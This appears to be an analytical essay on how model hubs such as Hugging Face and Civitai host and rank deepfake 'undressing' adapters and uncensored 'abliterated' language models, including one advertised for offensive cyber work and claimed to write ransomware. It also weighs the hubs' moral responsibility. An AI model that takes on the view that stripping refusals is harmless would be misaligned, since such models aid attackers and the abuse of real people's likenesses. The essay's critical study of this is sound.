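Hugging Face has a real defence for these files, because the uploaders had removed the words that would have revealed what the files were. Its failure to spot any one of them is therefore weak evidence that staff deliberately ignored it.

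The defence is weaker when one looks beyond the file's name. Civitai had announced its ban publicly and given uploaders a short period to retrieve their work, so another hub could expect to receive some of it. A few accounts had uploaded much of the celebrity material, and one account's profile mentioned the archiving project. Wagner and Cetinic's list also included each deleted model's file hash, which doesn't change when someone renames the file. Hugging Face could have asked them for the list and compared those hashes with the hashes of its own files. This would have missed modified copies but identified unmodified ones.

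404 Media asked Hugging Face several times for comment, and specifically how it planned to moderate the models, but got no reply. Those questions gave the company general knowledge that its servers held thousands of models banned elsewhere, though not necessarily the address of each.

About a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025) reported dozens of adapters for making pornography of female celebrities. The explicit file names made the purpose clear without hash matching. One adapter, for sexual content showing a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been up for almost five months.

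This time Hugging Face answered, and its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and asked people to report anything they knew of. She did not respond when Transformer asked whether the company searched for such models itself. After receiving the links, the company removed some of the models and left others, including a video model whose description alluded to a film the actress had made at 15. The main uploaders' accounts stayed open. A year earlier, Hugging Face executives had called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in *Teen Vogue*.

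Some models on the list Transformer had sent Hugging Face were still online on 24 July 2025, when Transformer updated its article. This is the best evidence in the record that Hugging Face knew of specific files and left them up. But Transformer had sent the list only shortly before publication, and staff may still have been working through it. Eleven months later, the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, as was some or all of the content from the other accounts Transformer had identified, though most of those accounts still existed.

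By then, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (June 2026) had reported that a single user was hosting over a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics, again with file names that disclosed their purpose. Transformer sent Hugging Face the links and had no reply by publication. A company that waits for reports could have missed this account, but it probably would have found it by searching its own file names for the words it had seen in 2025.

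### Formal notice in 2026

Bouchaud and Semenzin sent Hugging Face the findings of their audit of its Spaces before publishing them on 28 July 2026, and worked some of the company's feedback into the text. Two days later the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter to Delangue from its senior Democrat, Senator Margaret Hassan. She asked for answers by 20 August on how the company reviewed Spaces before they went public, how many it had removed, and how a victim could notify it.

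*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported on 30 July that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content. From then on, the company could hardly deny general knowledge of undressing tools on its site.

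Hassan's letter also records Hugging Face's reply to *Wired*. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

That claim is more plausible for adapters that people run at home than for Spaces. Each Space runs its own author's code, so one filter might not fit them all. But the hub's own computers process the photographs and prompts, and the audit found a few authors whose code already checked the finished picture. Hugging Face can also inspect files on a large scale. The eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, notes that a partner company scans models there for malicious code. That scan protects the person downloading the file, but it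 would not flag an undressing adapter or a language model that writes viruses on request.

### The model marketed for cyberattacks

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised in its title as "abliterated for offensive cyber". GLM-5.3 is an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that similar versions were still available. The same creator was offering another abliterated GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one version and not the others.

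If staff removed one model and similar ones stayed up, that on its own is a sign that staff hadn't seen the others, not that they knew about them and chose to keep them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 models resemble the removed one and staff have seen 20 of them. Having removed the first, staff would presumably remove most of the others they saw, so assume they leave up 30%, or 6 models. The 80 they never saw all stay up. Staff would then know about only 6 of the 86 remaining models, or 7%, compared with 20 of the original 100.

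Now suppose the 100 models belong to an account that has just had a model removed. Staff handling the removal could see the account's other uploads, so suppose they saw 80 of the 100. They leave up 30% of those, or 24, and the 20 they missed also stay up. Staff therefore know about 24 of the 44 models still up, or 55%. The inference that staff knew about a model is much stronger when something connects it to one they removed, such as the same uploader, wording or list of links. It is also stronger if the hub tends to leave up models it has seen, and the aftermath of Transformer's 2025 report gives some reason to suspect that it does.

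So Hugging Face probably knew about the same creator's other models, but may well not have known about the ransomware model until Stokel-Walker's article described it. Knowing about the other models wouldn't prove that the company broke its own rules. Staff may have looked at a model that refuses nothing, found no mention of attacks, and decided that nobody had "designed" it to break into computers.

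### The dispute over uncensored models

Many people who make uncensored models would agree with that reading. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used tool for removing refusals, calls the safety training of mainstream models "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that removing it just "turns a model into an answering machine". In his view, users decide what to ask, and most of what they ask is harmless.

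Security researchers made a related argument in 2021, when GitHub removed demonstration code for attacking four flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws, but the researchers objected that publishing such code once a fix is available is a normal part of their work. Some also suspected that GitHub was protecting Microsoft, its owner. GitHub's eventual policy focused on cases where attackers use GitHub's servers to deliver malware. If Hugging Face adopted the same policy, it could keep almost every uncensored model.

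Critics reply that hosting at this scale changes who can attack. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the hub "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but thought offering the finished model to everyone was different. The underlying models have also become more dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in separate tests, without its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request. Weidmann is right that his tool adds no skill, but the base model now has that skill, and its refusals may be the main obstacle left for a novice.

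Researchers disagree, and some have mixed feelings. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 work helped lay the scientific foundations for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

The October removal fits a compromise between the two camps, in which a hub keeps uncensored models unless their makers advertise them as weapons. Hugging Face has not announced such a rule or applied one consistently. Uploaders could also evade the rule easily by advertising the same file differently. The creator whose model Hugging Face removed still lists an abliterated GLM-5.3, under a title without the words "for offensive cyber".

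## Estimating how much the ranking added to the harm

When a boy uses an undressing adapter on a girl's photograph, how much the hub's ranking adds to the harm depends on whether he would have found that adapter, or another that worked as well, if the hub had only stored the file. If he would have, the ranking makes little difference to her, even if the hub's staff knew exactly what the adapter did and left it near the top of a list.

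Researchers have counted harmful models, logged what people ask for and tested the top-ranked tools, but none of these studies isolates the effect of ranking. The experiments that do isolate it studied rankings of music, hotels and research papers, so for now any estimate for a model hub depends on assumptions about how well those results apply.

### Counting the models

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used Civitai's public data interface to collect the records of 231,252 models and 40.6 million images from about two years up to the end of 2024. Of the adapters, 33,804 (15%) were flagged on the site as depicting a real person. The share of images that Civitai classed as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. One of the 30 most downloaded adapters, with 363,060 downloads, had a name that refers to undressing. Wagner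 and Cetinic suggest that popular tags probably help people find a model, so creators add words like "girl" or "sexy" to get seen. They did not test this, and Civitai does not disclose how tags affect visibility.

*Deepfakes on Demand*, the Oxford study of Civitai and Hugging Face, found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers examined some 15,000 image models on the two hubs more closely and labelled about 2,000 by hand as deepfake models, 96% of which targeted women. They could not compare the hubs' download figures directly, because Hugging Face reports downloads over the past month and Civitai reports them over a model's whole lifetime.

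The 100 most popular celebrity models on Civitai were downloaded about 1.43 million times in total, or 14,300 times each on average, while the rest averaged about 390. A popularity ranking would produce this pattern by sending more visitors to the models that are already ahead. A simple preference for the most famous actresses would produce it too, and a single set of totals isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

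Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, ran the broadest search. They searched eight hubs with 99 keywords drawn from the hubs' own rules, used a language model to sort the results, and found 23,947 image models whose pages advertised something that at least one hub bans or restricts. That definition includes ordinary pornography and copyrighted characters as well as abuse, and only 935 of the models were for real people's likenesses. They also left out models that only edit existing images, so their count would not include the undressing adapter.

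The average of 8,801 downloads per model may be misleading because one archive site, which republishes models from other hubs, accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the total. On Civitai, the average was 1,549. If the archive copies the original download counts along with the pages, some downloads are counted twice.

Counts of uncensored text models vary with what researchers treat as one model. Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored, abliterated or similar in July 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already counted 11,598 uncensored language models there. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories, but 8,164 of those held compressed copies and only 3,471 held original uncensored models.

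Models in the 2025 count averaged 15,461 downloads but only seven likes, so most of them can't have spent long near the top of Trending. Their users presumably arrived by searching, by following a link, or through other software. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that build in, recommend or default to an uncensored model. About 1% of the models had more than 100 likes, and those are the ones Trending could have helped.

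These counts rely mostly on what uploaders write. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* that this information can be incomplete or misleading, so the true numbers are probably higher.

### What people ask for

Civitai's bounties, which are paid requests for new models and images, are better evidence of demand than the large supply of models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 48% asked for adult material, and 323 asked for the likeness of a real person, a woman in 289 cases. Only 24 of the 323 were openly explicit, though Civitai's rules gave requesters a reason to be discreet. Requests for real people's likenesses continued after Civitai banned them in August 2024.

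The researchers counted what people requested but could not see what anyone did with the results. Only one person checked the deepfake labels, to limit exposure to the material. Still, bounties show that some of the demand doesn't depend on ranking, since nobody can rank a model that doesn't exist yet. They also show that a determined user can get what he wants cheaply, as about 84% of all bounties ended in an award and the average payment was between $5 and $6.

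Bouchaud and Semenzin measured demand on Hugging Face more directly in their 2026 audit. They put up their own image-editing Spaces, showed every visitor an error message instead of a picture, and logged the requests for a week. After removing duplicates, they had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of these as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Of the sexual requests, about 650 (83%) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and about 53 (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person.

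They call the 73% a lower bound because they had not presented their Spaces as adult tools, but it could also be too high. To protect privacy, they logged no accounts or devices, so they can't tell 800 people from 80 who each tried ten wordings. The error message may have raised the figure further, since someone set on undressing a classmate is likely to reword the request and try again, while someone who wanted a background removed can go to another tool.

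The log contains some indirect evidence about ranking. The researchers did not market their Spaces, yet more than a thousand different requests arrived within a week, presumably from people browsing or searching the site. If the audit had reported the Spaces' positions in Hugging Face's lists and how traffic changed with position, it would have come close to measuring the effect of rank.

### What the top of the list will do

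Bouchaud and Semenzin's audit also used a language model to read the source code of the most-liked Spaces in 14 kinds of generation task, up to 100 for each. Only 3% of the Spaces checked the output picture or video for explicit content, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph. The researchers then tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face listed first by default. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to make the person topless. Seven of the nine complied.

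So a visitor who tries whatever is at the top will probably get a tool that undresses people. To show that the ranking caused this, the audit would also have needed to test tools ranked around, say, hundredth. If seven in nine of those complied too, the ranking would have made no difference to the visitor's chance of getting such a tool. The audit also tested only nine models. If we treat them as a random sample, the result fits any true compliance rate from about 40% to 97%.

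Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least popular four-fifths. The popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub. Given one model from each group, a program using such features could pick the more downloaded one 86% of the time. The researchers did not include a model's place in any ranking among their 31 features, and they report associations without claiming causes.

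Their data do suggest limits on what Trending can explain. Of 967,002 models that were old and large enough to study, 93% had at most one like, so a list based on likes can have done almost nothing to promote them. Likes and downloads were also only moderately related, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean that both put the models in the same order). Wu and colleagues add that downloads include automated retrievals. Ten thousand downloads may therefore represent far fewer than ten thousand people.

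### Experiments on rank in other markets

The effect of ranking is hard to measure because popular items rise to the top, and being at the top makes them more popular. To separate the two effects, someone has to change the order for reasons unrelated to quality and see what people do.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (*Science*, 2006), did this with music. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 unknown songs to play, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the others into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, with counts starting from zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order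 for each person. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw one column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. This inequality was greater in the second experiment, which sorted the list, but that experiment also changed the layout, so the increase may not come from sorting alone. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another, although the best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded. Real markets also have advertising and far more than 48 items, and the researchers expected social influence to be stronger there.

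A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the popularity counts so that 12,207 participants saw unpopular songs presented as hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This suggests that bought likes, such as those that pushed the fake OpenAI model to the top of Trending, could win a model real users.

Salganik and colleagues measured how downloads were distributed across songs. For adapters that make fake nudes of real people, the total number of downloads matters more. If five adapters do the same job and a sorted list only moves users from the fourth to the first, just as many people have fake nudes made of them.

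*The Power of Rankings* used a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia varied the order of its hotel results. A hotel's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they booked it once they had looked. Moving up a place was worth $1.92 on average, less than researchers had estimated from data without an experiment. Comparing high-ranked and low-ranked models would probably overstate the effect of Trending in the same way. The results also suggest that rank works by saving people effort. If so, a high place would do little to persuade someone who doesn't want an undressing adapter, but it would help a mildly curious person who wouldn't have scrolled to page 40 to find one.

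The closest experiment to free downloads on a hub is Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018), *Being in the Right Place*, which shuffled the order of new economics papers in email alerts and tracked what economists downloaded. Papers at the top got disproportionately many downloads, even though these readers are trained to judge papers. The results showed that this was not because readers took the top place as a sign of quality.

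Studies of app stores don't randomize rankings, but they use data from real markets. Carare's *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand* (2012) used daily rankings of Apple's top 100 apps to estimate how today's rank affects tomorrow's demand. It found that consumers would pay about $4.50 more for the top app than for the same app without a rank. The effect fell steeply over the first few places but was still noticeable in the first half of the list. If hubs are similar, moving an adapter from first place to tenth would cause most of the drop in demand that moving it to fiftieth would.

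Featuring seems to give a shorter boost. Chaudhari and Byers (2017) found that downloads surged during Amazon's "Free App of the Day" promotion, but an app's sales rank returned to its earlier level within a few months. Amazon made the apps free and prominent at the same time, so some of the surge came from the price. The fading matters less for a dangerous adapter, because the people who downloaded it during the surge still have it.

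Labels can also affect how many tools people make. *The Effects of Consumer Search Costs on Entry* found that when Google Play divided its games into finer categories, the number of new games rose by 33% relative to other apps. Most of the increase came in niches that had been hard to find, and the average quality of new games fell. A hub that gives undressing tools their own tag may therefore get more of them, and an estimate based on one adapter's downloads would miss that increase.

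### A worked estimate

The figures in this estimate are invented. Suppose an undressing adapter gets 10,000 downloads while it is on a prominent list and would have had 4,000 without the listing, so the ranking brought in 6,000 extra users. Suppose also that 70% of them, or 4,200 people, would otherwise have found another tool that did the same thing. The other 1,800 would have given up or never started, so the ranking increased the number of people using such tools by 1,800, which is 18% of the adapter's downloads.

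With R for downloads when ranked, U for downloads when unranked and s for the share who find a substitute, the sum is

net downloads added = (R − U) × (1 − s).

The result depends heavily on s:

| Extra users who would find a substitute | Net downloads added | Share of the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,000 | 60% |
| 30% | 4,200 | 42% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 30% |
| 70% | 1,800 | 18% |
| 90% | 600 | 6% |

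Each ten-point increase in the substitution rate lowers the hub's contribution by 600 downloads. The estimate also depends on how many people would have found the adapter without the ranking. If 7,000 would have, the ranking brought in only 3,000, and at 70% substitution it added 900 downloads, or 9% of the total.

The ranking's share of the harm can also differ from its share of the downloads, because some users do worse things than others. Take an uncensored text model with the same invented figures, and suppose that 10% of the 4,000 determined users attack somebody with it, but only 2% of the 6,000 casual users who stumbled on it. That makes 400 + 120 = 520 attackers. Without the ranking, 4,200 of the casual users would have found a substitute, and 2% of them, or 84, would have become attackers anyway. Together with the 400 determined attackers, that makes 484. The ranking therefore accounts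 for 36 attackers, or about 7% of the total, compared with 18% of the downloads.

If the two rates are reversed, so that casual users are the more dangerous group, the ranking adds 180 of the 680 attackers, or 26%. This reversal is more likely for undressing models than for ransomware, because a bored teenager with a classmate's photo can do the damage in a minute.

### Whether users would find a substitute

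No study has measured the substitution rate, although several show that substitutes exist. Wang and colleagues found that model hubs had copied 41% of the models in their sample from other sites. The archive site still hosted 997 models, or 12% of those in the sample, that had disappeared from the hub that first hosted them. Compressed copies of uncensored text models are also substitutes, and they outnumber the originals by more than two to one.

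Banning or hiding models can also cause displacement, in which models or users move to another site. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, a month before it banned models of real people, and the next day many harmful models from Civitai appeared on the archive. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but it looks more like someone making backups. Few uploaders seem to have left Civitai, since 451 new harmful models appeared there in April and 446 in May. Models were also re-uploaded to Hugging Face after the May ban, but nobody has reported how many users moved too.

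Some people would not have found and run the same fine-tune elsewhere, because some give up at each additional step, such as learning that another site exists, working out which file is the right one and getting it to run. The Expedia experiment supports this, since rank would hardly matter if people were happy to keep looking. Spaces users would probably give up more often than people who download, since some of them could not run an adapter at home. A determined user, however, can post a bounty.

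The estimate also depends on where people would find a substitute. Suppose that of the 4,200 people who would have found another tool, 3,600 would have found it a few lines further down the same hub's list and 600 on another site. If the hub demotes only one adapter, all 4,200 can still find a tool that way. If it demotes every undressing adapter, the 3,600 lose their easy alternative. Suppose 900 of them go to another site and the rest give up. Then only 1,500 of the 6,000 extra users still get a tool, and the ranking accounts for 4,500 of the adapter's 10,000 downloads, or 45% instead of 18%.

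Both figures are correct, but the 18% applies to the hub's decision about one file and the 45% to its policy for the whole class. If a hub argues that its ranking of one undressing adapter made no difference because it lists 39 others, that argument depends on the hub's own choice to list them.

### What the hub could measure

A hub probably already has most of the missing data. Its server logs should show which list a visitor was looking at, the adapter's position in it, whether the visitor clicked, and what else the same account downloaded afterwards. For a particular victim, the most useful record is how the person who used the adapter got to it. The ranking played no part if he typed the adapter's exact name into the search box or followed a link from a chat group, but it may have if he clicked on the adapter in Trending. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 downloads came through the list, including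 1,000 by people who would have found the adapter anyway. The chance that the ranking made the difference for any one of those 7,000 is then 1,800 ÷ 7,000, or 26%, instead of 18%.

A randomised experiment would be better. The hub would show half of its visitors the normal order and the other half an order in which certain models rank lower. Comparing downloads of those models between the two halves would show how many extra users the normal order brings them, and comparing downloads of similar models would show how many users switched to a substitute on the same site. The experiment could be short. If each half had 200,000 visitors, and the models got 1,000 downloads under the normal order and 400 under the other, the gap of 600 would be about 16 times what chance typically produces.

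No hub should keep an undressing adapter on a prominent list for half of its visitors to measure the effect. If staff know what it is, they should take it down. They could instead run the experiment on harmless adapters, such as drawing styles. That would give a fair estimate of how many extra users a prominent position brings, but a poor estimate of how many would otherwise have found a similar adapter elsewhere, because someone looking for a watercolour style may give up more easily than someone who wants fake nudes of a particular person.

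Hubs have also changed their rankings for other reasons, and logs from before and after those changes would be nearly as useful. When Civitai put its official checkpoints first in the "Hot" order, everything else moved down one place for each official checkpoint. The number of official checkpoints differs between base models, so Civitai could check whether downloads fell most where models had moved furthest. Its daily auction of homepage spots for LoRAs allows a similar comparison, because the lowest winning bid and the highest losing bid may be only a few Buzz apart, but only the winner is featured.

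An outsider could do part of this work on Hugging Face, which publishes each model's trending score, likes and downloads, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models. The download figure covers the past 30 days, so for a model less than a month old, each day's increase equals that day's downloads. The Trending list shows 30 models per page. An outsider could record the figures daily and compare new models ranked 29th and 30th with those ranked 31st and 32nd, which have almost the same score but appear on the second page.

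A comparison like that would measure the effect of the page break, which is probably much smaller than the effect of ranking first. It would also leave the substitution rate unknown, because outsiders can't see what people who missed a model downloaded instead. The hub can see those downloads on its own site. To find out how many people went to other sites, it would have to compare records with other hubs or ask users, and someone looking for an undressing tool has little reason to answer honestly.

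## Weighing moral responsibility for promoting someone else's model

Even if a hub could count exactly how many extra people its ranking had led to an undressing adapter, it would not know whether it was to blame for what they did. A boy who uses the adapter on a classmate's photograph is plainly to blame, and so is the uploader who made it for that purpose. The hub is harder to judge, partly because "promoting" a model can mean causing a harm, contributing to a harm that someone else causes, or endorsing the tool that person used.

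### Causing, contributing and endorsing

In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or at least potentially causal, to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal with full responsibility for it. Involvement with no causal effect, such as pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past, falls short of complicity.

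On these definitions, the boy causes the harm to the girl, and the hub would join him as a principal only if it shared his plan. Nobody who runs an automatic list has a plan about her, so the hub's part is nearly always a contribution, and people disagree about how much that matters. Endorsement is separate from contribution. If staff feature the adapter and nobody clicks on it, they have approved of something they shouldn't have, but they haven't added to any harm.

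| Act | What it contributes to the harm | Does it endorse the adapter? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | A copy, for anyone who gets it from this hub | No |
| Indexing for search | A way to find it, for people already looking | No |
| Tagging | The same, plus a warning to others | Only if staff choose a tag that praises it |
| Ranking by popularity | Users who were not looking for it | Barely, since the order reflects other users' likes |
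| Featuring | The same, probably for a shorter time | Yes, if staff chose it |
| Selling placement | The same | Not by intention, though visitors may think so |
| Rewarding creation | Possibly the adapter's existence | It accepts the request, if anyone read it |
| Running the model | The picture itself | Barely |

Doing nothing can also be a contribution. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to their book, gives the example of someone who knows about a crime and doesn't report it. If the criminals commit another because they know nobody will report them, the witness has contributed to the second crime. After Transformer's 2025 report on adapters for celebrity pornography, Hugging Face left most of the uploaders' accounts open. If those uploaders concluded that they could carry on, the company's inaction contributed to whatever they uploaded next.

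### Taking part in someone else's wrong

A hub may argue that its contribution was too small to make it responsible. The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects this argument for people who act together. In *Problematic Accountability*, a chapter of his book, he holds the airmen who bombed Dresden accountable even though no single airman made a difference to the result. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes the principle behind this, which is that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference that person made.

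Kutz's principle depends on a shared goal, as when one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic. A hub and the boy have no such goal, since he wants a naked picture of his classmate and the hub wants visitors and revenue. In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz calls helping others do wrong without intentionally promoting it "facilitation", and he discusses it separately from joint action. His principle therefore doesn't apply to ordinary ranking. It comes closer to applying when staff read a request for an undressing adapter and let the bounty or commission go ahead, because they then share at least the buyer's immediate aim of getting the adapter.

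The principle fits the hub's own employees better, since they run the hub together. One of Kutz's examples is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in land mines. Another is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory gets its money from the US Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. The programmer who maintains a hub's popularity formula could make a similar excuse, and Kutz would not accept it from either of them.

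Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz argues that Miriam can't sincerely sustain her disclaimer, but some people are very good at deceiving themselves. Pauer-Studer would ask instead whether people's descriptions of their roles are coherent, given what their institution does. This test works better for companies, because outsiders can compare a company's account of itself with its practices without guessing at anyone's state of mind. Civitai could not coherently call itself a passive host while auctioning places on its homepage and choosing which models its generator will load.

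### Degrees of blame

Lepora and Goodin allow for blame without a shared goal. The online guide expresses their view as a sum, which in shorter notation is

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S).

B is how bad the wrong is. R is the helper's responsibility, which depends on how freely the helper acted and what the helper knew. C is the size of the helper's contribution, and S is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but R is zero, so the teller isn't to blame.

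Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and take some invented scores. Digitally undressing a schoolgirl scores 0.9 for badness, and the hub shares none of the boy's purpose. If the adapter trends without anyone at the hub looking at it, R might be 0.3, because staff should have expected such things, and C might be 0.2. Blame is then 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.054. If staff examine the adapter and feature it, and this helps the boy exactly as much, C stays at 0.2 but R rises to 0.9, so blame triples to 0.162. If the hub instead runs the adapter without anyone looking, R stays at 0.3, but C might be 0.6 because the hub's computers make the picture, and blame is again 0.162. A hub that runs whatever users upload can therefore be as blameworthy as one that knowingly features something harmful.

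Profit is not one of the quantities. Civitai has a reason to want users to spend Buzz on its generator, but that doesn't mean it wants the girl humiliated, so S would stay near zero unless the hub set out to attract people who undress others. It is still fair to expect a company that earns money from an activity to pay for checking it, and people should be more suspicious of a company's ignorance when that ignorance is profitable.

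The sum works better as a checklist than as a measure of blame. Its second half ignores how bad the wrong is, so sharing the purpose of a petty wrong would add as much blame as sharing the purpose of a terrible one.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Many people contribute to a ranking. An engineer decides to count likes, a manager makes Trending the default, an executive decides how many moderators to hire, and thousands of users click. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this "problem of many hands" among public officials in 1980 and returned to it in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). He holds people responsible for an outcome if their actions or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

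Normally something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. A hub can point out that most people its ranking led to the adapter would have found a similar tool anyway. Thompson answers that if this excuse works for one party, it works for all. Hugging Face could point to Civitai, Civitai to an archive site, and the archive site back to Hugging Face, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore also counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nothing else been enough to produce that outcome.

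This changes the estimate in the previous section. Under the ordinary test, the ranking was a cause of only 1,800 people having such a tool, but under Thompson's test it was a cause of all 6,000 extra users having one.

I think Thompson is right about who took part, but the availability of the tool elsewhere still affects what the hub should do next. If most users would get it from another site, the hub's moderators might prevent more harm by shutting down the Spaces that let users make fake nudes of real people in the browser than by demoting one adapter. Hubs also partly affect how many substitutes are available. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share the file hashes of models they remove and tell one another about removals. If a hub won't help other sites find copies, the existence of those copies is a poor excuse for promoting the model.

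Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither negligent nor deliberate. On Thompson's account, executives can be responsible for a particular mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By the summer of 2026, Hugging Face had heard from journalists, auditors and a US senator about tools for making fake nudes, so even if its staff didn't know about a particular undressing adapter, they should have expected adapters of that kind.

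### No order is neutral

A hub can argue that it had to put some model first, because every list needs an order. In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021), Daphne Keller, a former lawyer for Google, examines the popular view that platforms are responsible for what they choose to amplify but not for what users say. She defines amplification as features that give content more exposure than basic hosting does. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' choices affect misuse, uses the word more broadly to include hosting harmful models and moderating them badly. In the worked estimate, the broader definition covers all 10,000 downloads, while Keller's covers 6,000.

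Keller calls herself "largely a skeptic" about regulating amplification, partly because nobody can say what an unamplified service would look like. A feed that shows the newest posts first rewards whoever posts most often. Sorting by votes can bring dangerous stunts to the top, and organised groups can rig the votes. False stories also spread on WhatsApp, which doesn't rank anything. Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft and Cornell, similarly argues in *Do Not Recommend?* (2022) that content has no "normal" reach to compare with, because how far it travels tomorrow depends on who happens to see it today.

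Model hubs have the same problem. Sorting by newest would favour accounts that upload in bulk, including those that copied Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face, and sorting by total downloads would favour old models. A random order would give each model an equal chance of appearing on the first page, but with 3 million models and 30 on a page, that chance would be 1 in 100,000. If the hub held 40 undressing adapters, about one first page in 2,500 would include one. Visitors would hardly ever come across an undressing adapter by accident, but they would hardly ever come across a good speech recogniser either.

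Thompson compares officials who say they had no choice to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chose between those options, even though he did not create them. Similarly, regulators may have had to accept the risks of drilling in deep water, but they could have made the oil companies spend more on safety. A hub has to list its models in some order, so nobody can fairly blame it for that. But people can blame it for keeping a popularity list that requires no review if it knows what reaches the top and could have had someone check new models before they appeared on the first few pages.

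A popularity sort also reflects little of the hub's judgement about any one model. The experiments with hotels and economics papers only weakly support the idea that users take a high ranking as approval. Users have better reason to infer approval from a heading such as "Featured Models".

### What demotion costs

People who want more action from hubs often say that demotion is cheap, which is probably true for the first few pages. Suppose staff check every model that enters the first ten pages, which hold 300 models, and 30 new ones enter each day. At ten minutes each, the checks would take five hours a day, which a company with Hugging Face's revenue can afford. Checking all 3 million models at that speed would take 500,000 hours.

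The effect of a demotion is harder to predict. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them, and that the results depend on both the design and users' behaviour. In his simulation, making a post 10% less visible hardly changed its reach, but making it 20% less visible cut its reach tenfold. He doubts that engineers have much control over such effects. In 2018 Facebook changed its formula to favour posts from friends and family, but posts that provoked outrage gained instead.

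This excuse is weaker for hubs. Hugging Face publishes a single daily top 20, which suggests that everyone sees the same Trending list, and models don't spread from follower to follower as posts do. But likes raise a model's rank, which brings it more likes, so a small penalty could have a larger effect than staff intended. Narayanan also points out that a platform has almost complete control over its recommendations, while a person's query limits the search results. By that reasoning, a hub is more responsible for its default ranking than for the results it gives someone who searches for an undressing tool by name.

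Demotion also harms other people. Keller warns that companies under legal pressure tend to suppress lawful material to protect themselves, and that their software is bad at judging context. YouTube, for example, has deleted videos that documented war crimes in Syria. US courts may also treat a platform's ranking as protected speech.

Gillespie argues that demotion is a form of content moderation, although companies often treat it as a matter of product quality. Companies like it partly because it draws fewer accusations of censorship than removal and lets them keep earning from users who seek the material out. Demotion is also harder to notice than removal, so people may never learn that their work was demoted. Hugging Face's power to "unrank" models deserves the same suspicion, since an uploader can't easily tell a penalty from a lack of interest.

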